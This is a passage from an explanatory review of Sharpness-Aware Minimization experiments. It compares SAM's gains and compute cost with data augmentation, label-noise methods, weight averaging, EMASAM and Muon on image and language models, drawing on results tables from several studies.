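Foret and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-100 with and without SAM, using three levels of augmentation. Basic augmentation is the usual crop and flip. Cutout also blanks out a random square of each image. AutoAugment applies combinations of operations found by an automated search. One of the networks used ShakeDrop, a regulariser that randomly distorts the output of residual blocks during training. Each cell gives the test error without SAM, then with it.

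| Network | Basic | Cutout | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 1,800 epochs | 19.1% → 16.3% | 17.4% → 14.0% | 16.1% → 12.8% |
| PyramidNet | 19.7% → 14.6% | 16.4% → 12.6% | 14.6% → 11.6% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 14.5% → 13.3% | 11.8% → 11.3% | 10.6% → 10.3% |

In the first two networks, SAM with basic augmentation did about as well as AutoAugment without SAM. Their error rates were 16.3% and 16.1% in the first network, and both were 14.6% in the second. SAM could therefore replace AutoAugment here, but using both was clearly better. When the WideResNet trained for only 200 epochs, AutoAugment alone did better than SAM with basic augmentation, with 15.8% error against 16.5%.

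Stronger augmentation didn't reduce SAM's benefit in the WideResNet, where SAM cut error by 2.8 percentage points with basic augmentation and 3.3 with AutoAugment. SAM's benefit overlaps much more with ShakeDrop's. In the PyramidNet with AutoAugment, ShakeDrop alone cut error from 14.6% to 10.6%, and adding SAM cut it by only another 0.3 points.

It is harder to tell whether SAM could replace label smoothing. All of Foret and colleagues' ImageNet runs used label smoothing with α = 0.1, as did every run in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*. SAM improved accuracy on top of label smoothing in both sets of experiments, but neither removed the smoothing to test whether SAM made it unnecessary.

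### Transformers and small training sets

Chen and colleagues compared SAM with a strong augmentation recipe, mixup plus RandAugment, on all of ImageNet and on random subsets of it. The table gives accuracy on the same validation images.

| Network and training images | Ordinary | SAM | Strong augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, all | 78.5% | 79.3% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| ViT-B/16, all | 74.6% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
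| Mixer-B/16, all | 66.4% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-152, a tenth | 54.6% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a tenth | 32.8% | 46.1% | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Mixer-B/16, a tenth | 21.0% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 51.0% |

On the full dataset, SAM matched or slightly beat strong augmentation in every network, and the transformer and the Mixer did best with SAM and augmentation combined. With a tenth of the images, the ResNet gained more from augmentation, while the transformer gained far more from SAM and nothing further from adding augmentation. The Mixer scored 7.5 points higher with both than with SAM alone.

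The comparison slightly favours SAM, because Chen and colleagues left the length of training unchanged when they added it, so the SAM networks were trained with about twice as much computation.

SAM also helped less when there was more data. Chen and colleagues pretrained the three networks with SAM on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet without SAM. The gains from SAM were 0.3 points for the ResNet, 1.4 for the transformer and 2.3 for the Mixer, compared with 0.8, 5.3 and 11.0 when they trained the networks from scratch. When Foret and colleagues fine-tuned EfficientNet-L2, a very large network pretrained on extra images, SAM reduced its ImageNet error only from 11.8% to 11.4%.

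### Training on wrong labels

SAM outperforms mixup most when many of the training labels are wrong. Foret and colleagues randomly changed a fraction of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained a ResNet-32 on the altered data, and tested it on correct labels. They tried mixup with β = 1, 8, 16 and 32 and kept the best result at each noise level.

| Wrong labels | SGD | Mixup | Mixup, as reported in earlier work | SAM | MentorMix, as reported in earlier work |
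|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 86.8% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

SAM's advantage over mixup depends partly on which mixup results we use. With 80% of labels wrong, SAM beat Foret and colleagues' own mixup runs by 7.7 points but the earlier published result by only 1.0. It was still ahead at every noise level, which is impressive for a method not designed for noisy labels. Baek and colleagues' experiments suggest that SAM works mainly through the parameter-output Jacobian.

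MentorMix, which combines mixup with lower weights for suspicious labels, did slightly better than SAM. Foret and colleagues nearly matched it by training a second network with SAM on the labels that the first one predicted. They also suggested replacing mixup with SAM in methods like MentorMix, but they didn't test that or try SAM and mixup together.

### What else could the second gradient buy?

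SAM can't compute its two gradients in parallel because the first determines where it computes the second. A fair comparison must therefore give the other method the same amount of computation, most obviously through longer training. For their CIFAR experiments, Foret and colleagues ran ordinary training for both the standard number of epochs and twice that number, then reported the better result.

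Their ImageNet results make it possible to match the number of gradients directly. The table gives test error.

| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

With the smaller budget, the ResNet-50 did slightly better with longer ordinary training than with SAM. SAM did better in all the other comparisons, by up to 2.9 points. Ordinary training stopped improving results after 200 epochs and then made the two larger networks worse, whereas SAM kept improving results up to 400 epochs. SAM's second gradient is therefore most worthwhile when a network has trained long enough to overfit.

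This may explain why recent gains on ResNet-50 look so small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* reports that SAM raised accuracy from 77.35% to 77.99% with 120 epochs of training. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, report a rise from 76.45% to 76.71% with 100 epochs. Foret and colleagues gained 0.6 points by extending ordinary training from 100 to 200 epochs, so neither result shows that SAM was the best use of the extra computation.

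### Getting the benefit for less

The simplest way to reduce SAM's extra computation is to use it only near the end of training. In Zhou and colleagues' optimiser-switching experiments, using SAM for only the last 25 of 200 epochs gave nearly the full benefit. This schedule needs 12.5% more gradient computations than ordinary training, compared with 100% more when SAM is used throughout.

Weight averaging takes even less compute because it needs no extra gradients. It averages the weights from many points in an ordinary training run. Kaddour and colleagues compared it with SAM in 2022 on 42 tasks involving images, text and graphs. Neither method helped on every task. SAM did better on most of the text tasks, which included question answering, and averaging did better on the graph tasks.

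Weight averaging can also flatten the loss. In Kaddour and colleagues' WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the median λmax across training batches was 673 with SGD, 265 with averaging, 237 with SAM and 117 with both SAM and averaging. But for a network that summarises computer code, averaging left λmax unchanged at about 17, while SAM lowered it to 11. In both cases, combining them gave the flattest minimum and the best test performance.

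EMASAM, Ratchatorn and Tanaka's method, combines averaging with a SAM-like step and needs only one gradient. It keeps a running average w̄ of the weights w and computes the gradient at

w̄ + ρ·(w − w̄)/‖w − w̄‖

with ρ = 2. It then applies that gradient to w and uses the averaged weights for testing. The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Ordinary training used SGD for the residual networks and AdamW for the transformer.

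| Method | Gradients per step | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 77.21% | 81.50% | 76.45% | 69.16% |
| Weight averaging | 1 | 81.50% | 81.96% | 76.51% | 71.04% |
| SAM | 2 | 79.41% | 84.05% | 76.71% | 71.19% |
| EMASAM | 1 | 82.34% | 82.96% | 76.87% | 72.00% |

EMASAM beat SAM in three of the four settings with half the computation, but weight averaging alone accounts for much of its gain. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, averaging alone improved on SGD by 4.3 points, compared with 5.1 for EMASAM. Ratchatorn and Tanaka did not test SAM with averaged weights, the combination that worked best for Kaddour and colleagues. They also tuned EMASAM's ρ, choosing 2 from nine values for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, but left SAM's at its default of 0.05 throughout. For the transformer used in both studies,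 Chen and colleagues found that SAM worked best with ρ = 0.2, and it gained 5.3 points in their experiment but only 2.0 in Ratchatorn and Tanaka's.

EMASAM also resembles SAM only loosely. The direction from w̄ to w follows the network's recent updates, which mostly lower the loss. If w is more than 2 away from w̄, EMASAM computes its gradient at a point between them, rather than at a point chosen for its high loss. Ratchatorn and Tanaka call this a softer stand-in for the worst case, but they measured accuracy, not sharpness, so it isn't clear that the method finds flatter minima.

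Other variants compute the second gradient only on some steps. SS-SAM selects these steps at random, and in Ratchatorn and Tanaka's experiments it used SAM on half of all steps. The transformer reached 69.58% with SS-SAM, which kept little of SAM's gain. AE-SAM selects steps according to the local shape of the loss and reached 72.06%, slightly above both SAM and EMASAM. Each method has only one ImageNet figure, without error bars, so such small differences don't establish a ranking.

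### Is SAM used to train large language models?

There is little public evidence that developers of large language models used SAM for pretraining in 2025 or 2026. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied it successfully to language modelling, particularly at scale. The main exception they named for text was fine-tuning, which moves the weights only a short way from where they start. Developers don't publish every detail of their training, so some may have used SAM privately.

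In Singh and colleagues' tests, SAM usually worked best at the smallest radius they tried, and larger values quickly made the loss worse. Even the best radius did slightly worse than AdamW at most model sizes, so it was probably better not to use SAM at all. Increasing the radius gradually prevented SAM's instability at 1.2 billion parameters, but SAM then only matched AdamW's loss of 3.08.

Regularisers also have less overfitting to prevent in pretraining. Singh and colleagues never trained on the same batch of text twice, so their models had little chance to memorise it. Their modified version of SAM, Functional-SAM, still lowered the loss, and they expect larger gains on noisier or repeated text.

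Training on more text looks like a much better use of computation than Functional-SAM. For a model with 117.9 million parameters, 10,000 steps on 1.3 billion tokens gave a loss of 3.28 with AdamW and 3.25 with preconditioned Functional-SAM, which needed twice as many gradients. In a second set of runs, Singh and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly twice as much text for this model, and AdamW reached a loss of 3.12. The two sets of runs may have differed in other settings, but the drop of 0.16 from longer training is more than five times the drop of 0.03 from Functional-SAM. The comparison would be different for a developer who had run out of new text.

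### Combining SAM with Muon

Muon is an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a long list of numbers. It averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix M, writes M as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and updates the weights along UVᵀ. This sets all the non-zero singular values to 1, so no single direction dominates the update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* describes Muon as part of many leading language-model training setups, citing DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 for their use of Muon, not SAM.

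The paper tests whether the two methods work together on ImageNet. It also tests a spectral version of SAM, which applies the same UVᵀ operation to the gradient in the uphill step. The table shows mean validation accuracy over three runs.

| Network and optimiser | Without SAM | Standard SAM | Spectral SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, AdamW | 74.26% | 79.17% | 78.71% |
| ViT-S/16, Muon | 74.95% | 79.97% | 80.23% |
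| ResNet-50, SGD | 77.35% | 77.99% | 77.77% |
| ResNet-50, Muon | 77.05% | 77.84% | 78.55% |

Standard SAM improved the transformer by about 5 points with either optimiser, so Muon doesn't make SAM redundant. Spectral SAM beat standard SAM only with Muon. Its lead on the transformer is only 0.26 points and may partly come from tuning. Spectral SAM has two radii, so its search covered 24 combinations, compared with four settings for standard SAM, and the settings were selected on the same validation images used for the results in the table. All the methods also trained for the same number of epochs, so the SAM variants again used twice as many gradients as the methods without SAM.

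Those experiments did not include language models, but Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as well as image classifiers in *Sharpness-Aware Muon*. Their MuSAM method adds SAM's standard uphill step to Muon. Their MoMuSAM method moves uphill along the previous step's momentum, which Muon has already computed, so it needs only one gradient per step. They report that MuSAM beat the existing methods in most cases and that MoMuSAM did best overall.

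Zhai and colleagues argue that momentum gives a steadier uphill direction than a single batch. Under their assumptions, they bound how far the estimated rise in loss falls short of the rise along the true gradient. As a share of the radius, this bound stays constant for MuSAM but shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T steps for MoMuSAM, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. A more accurate direction may not be why SAM works, though. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM lost most of its benefit when they computed the uphill step on the full training set, which removes the noise. MoMuSAM's lower compute use is a stronger argument for it, but a 124-million-parameter model is far too small to show whether the method would help at the scale where developers now use Muon.
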